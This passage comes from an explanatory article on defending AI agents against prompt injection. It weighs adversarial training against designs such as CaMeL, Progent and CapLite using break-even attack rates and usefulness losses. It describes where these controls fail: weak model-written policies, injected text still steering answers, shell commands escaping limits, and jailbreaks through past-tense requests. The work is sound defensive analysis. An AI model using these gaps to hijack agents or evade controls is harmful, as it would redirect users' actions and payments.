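| CapLite | 28.1 | 0.00 | 17.1 | 1.8% |

These break-even rates are higher than those for training, partly because the attack rarely worked even without a defence. If the attack had always worked, CaMeL's rate would be about 0.3%. The designs still reduced performance on ordinary work far more than the training methods did.

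Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the agent's own model, which has to write the program or rules that protect it. Small models wrote Progent policies that let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL failed more safely because most faulty programs didn't run, but on one model programs failed to run in 68% of episodes.

CapLite takes the rules from the tools' descriptions instead. The model must commit to every action that changes something, such as a payment, before it reads any untrusted text. Ordinary code then checks that the recipient, amount and similar details appear in the user's request. No attack succeeded in 13,935 episodes. By design, injected text can't add or redirect a payment, whatever its wording, but it can still influence the agent's final answer and the body of a message. A user who asks the agent to pay the amount on a bill would have to confirm the payment,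 and the test counted such cases as failures.

The loss in clean-task completion depends heavily on the set-up. In the tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL lowered Qwen3-4B's clean-task completion only from 61.86% to 57.73% while cutting the average ASR from 33.29% to 1.71%, for a break-even rate of about 0.13%. Tool documentation can affect the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that, to be reasonably useful, CaMeL needs a description of what each tool returns, because it writes its program before seeing any output. The paper presents adding these descriptions as a modest, one-time job.

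These designs can also fail to help. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL-style and Progent controls on agents that run shell commands. Neither control measurably reduced attack success, and Progent cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility data. The only added defence that measurably helped was one inside the model. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations of the two designs. A plausible explanation is that one shell command can do so many things that permission to run it puts few limits on what the agent does.

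Simpler limits can help by reducing H, the average harm of a hijack. If a confirmation step for large payments lowers H from 100 completed tasks to 10, the RL-Hammer agent's break-even attack rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. A developer should put such limits in place before deciding how much usefulness to give up for training.

### The case for training and its critics

The argument for training as a base layer is that every other defence has gaps. Filters miss some attacks, and limits imposed outside the model can't detect a dishonest email summary. Training also adds little computation at run time. PIPETTE's written reasoning changed Qwen3-4B's token use by between −28% and +16%, depending on the type of task, while CaMeL more than tripled average token use in the CapLite tests. Developers' results with models such as GPT-5.6 suggest that training can greatly reduce attack success without making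 a model unusable.

Critics doubt that such gains can be measured well enough to justify a decision. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work on adversarial attacks might bring no meaningful progress. They argued that defences such as training on known attacks give no security that anyone can formally quantify. They agreed that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but saw little improvement in the worst case. They also worried that layers of undisclosed safeguards, though useful to users, prevent outsiders from testing a system properly.

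In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) agree with much of this diagnosis and propose a remedy. Most jailbreak tests don't separate whether an attack changed the model's behaviour from whether the new behaviour is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues suggest tasks with a clear answer, such as getting a key from a model trained to withhold it unless given a hidden input. An attack either extracts the key or doesn't, so no judge model has to assess harm. The paper doesn't oppose adversarial training, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and Casper, who worked on training methods described earlier, co-wrote it.

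They also give arguments against their own proposal. Simple tasks can create false confidence because real attackers aren't bound by the limits of a test. People studying real models found weaknesses to past-tense and polite requests that automated attacks had missed. Defenders of language models can also filter answers by their meaning, an option that defenders of image classifiers lacked.

These criticisms weaken the break-even rule more for jailbreaks than for injections. If a judge counts useless answers as successful attacks, a fall in ASR may prevent no harm, so it makes no sense to multiply it by H. Rando and colleagues agree that the success of attacks on agents is often directly measurable, since a program can often check whether money moved or a file disappeared. Their distinction between average and worst cases still applies to agents, because the rule depends on future attackers'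 success rates and a developer can measure only those of present attackers.

People who prefer limits outside the model go further and argue that security shouldn't depend on the model's judgment at all. They have the better argument for actions that code can check, such as payments to a named recipient. Their argument is weaker for open-ended work, where the limits either block too much or, as in the shell tests, permit too much. Training is most useful for reducing the harm that remains once simple limits and filters are in place.

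### Adopting, delaying and stopping

A developer should adopt adversarial training if its benefits outweigh its harms even under pessimistic assumptions. The developer should assume the high end of the estimated loss on ordinary tasks, including harmless requests that resemble attacks. They should also assume the low end of the estimated fall in ASR, measured with all other defences running and with adaptive attacks from families left out of training. If the resulting break-even attack rate is below the lowest attack rate the developer considers plausible, training is justified despite the blindness.

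Measuring the change in usefulness can require a large test. If the models before and after training score differently on 10% of tasks, a developer needs about 4,000 tasks to measure the difference to within one percentage point. With 97 tasks, a loss of a few points is hard to tell from chance.

Delaying adoption makes sense when the plausible attack rates fall on both sides of the break-even rate, a study could narrow that range at a reasonable cost, and other defences limit the harm meanwhile. A developer should also wait if small trial runs of the same recipe give very different results, or if there is no test for over-refusal or for unseen attacks, since one side of the rule then can't be measured. The delay needs a limit, such as a number of tasks after which the developer decides on the evidence available.

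During a run, the rule limits how much usefulness the model can lose. If q is 0.05%, H is 100 and the ASR has fallen by 50 points, the model can lose up to 2.5 points on clean tasks. A checkpoint that has lost more isn't worth keeping. The developer should also stop the run if the training attack keeps getting weaker while a different attack gets stronger, because the measured fall in ASR then no longer represents the threat.

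Each later round of training needs its own justification. Suppose another round would lower the ASR by two percentage points and usefulness by one. With H = 100, that round is worthwhile only if attackers target more than about 0.5% of tasks, even if the first round was worthwhile at a tenth of that rate. After release, the developer should recalculate using the attacks that actually occur, and return to an earlier checkpoint if it would have led to smaller losses.
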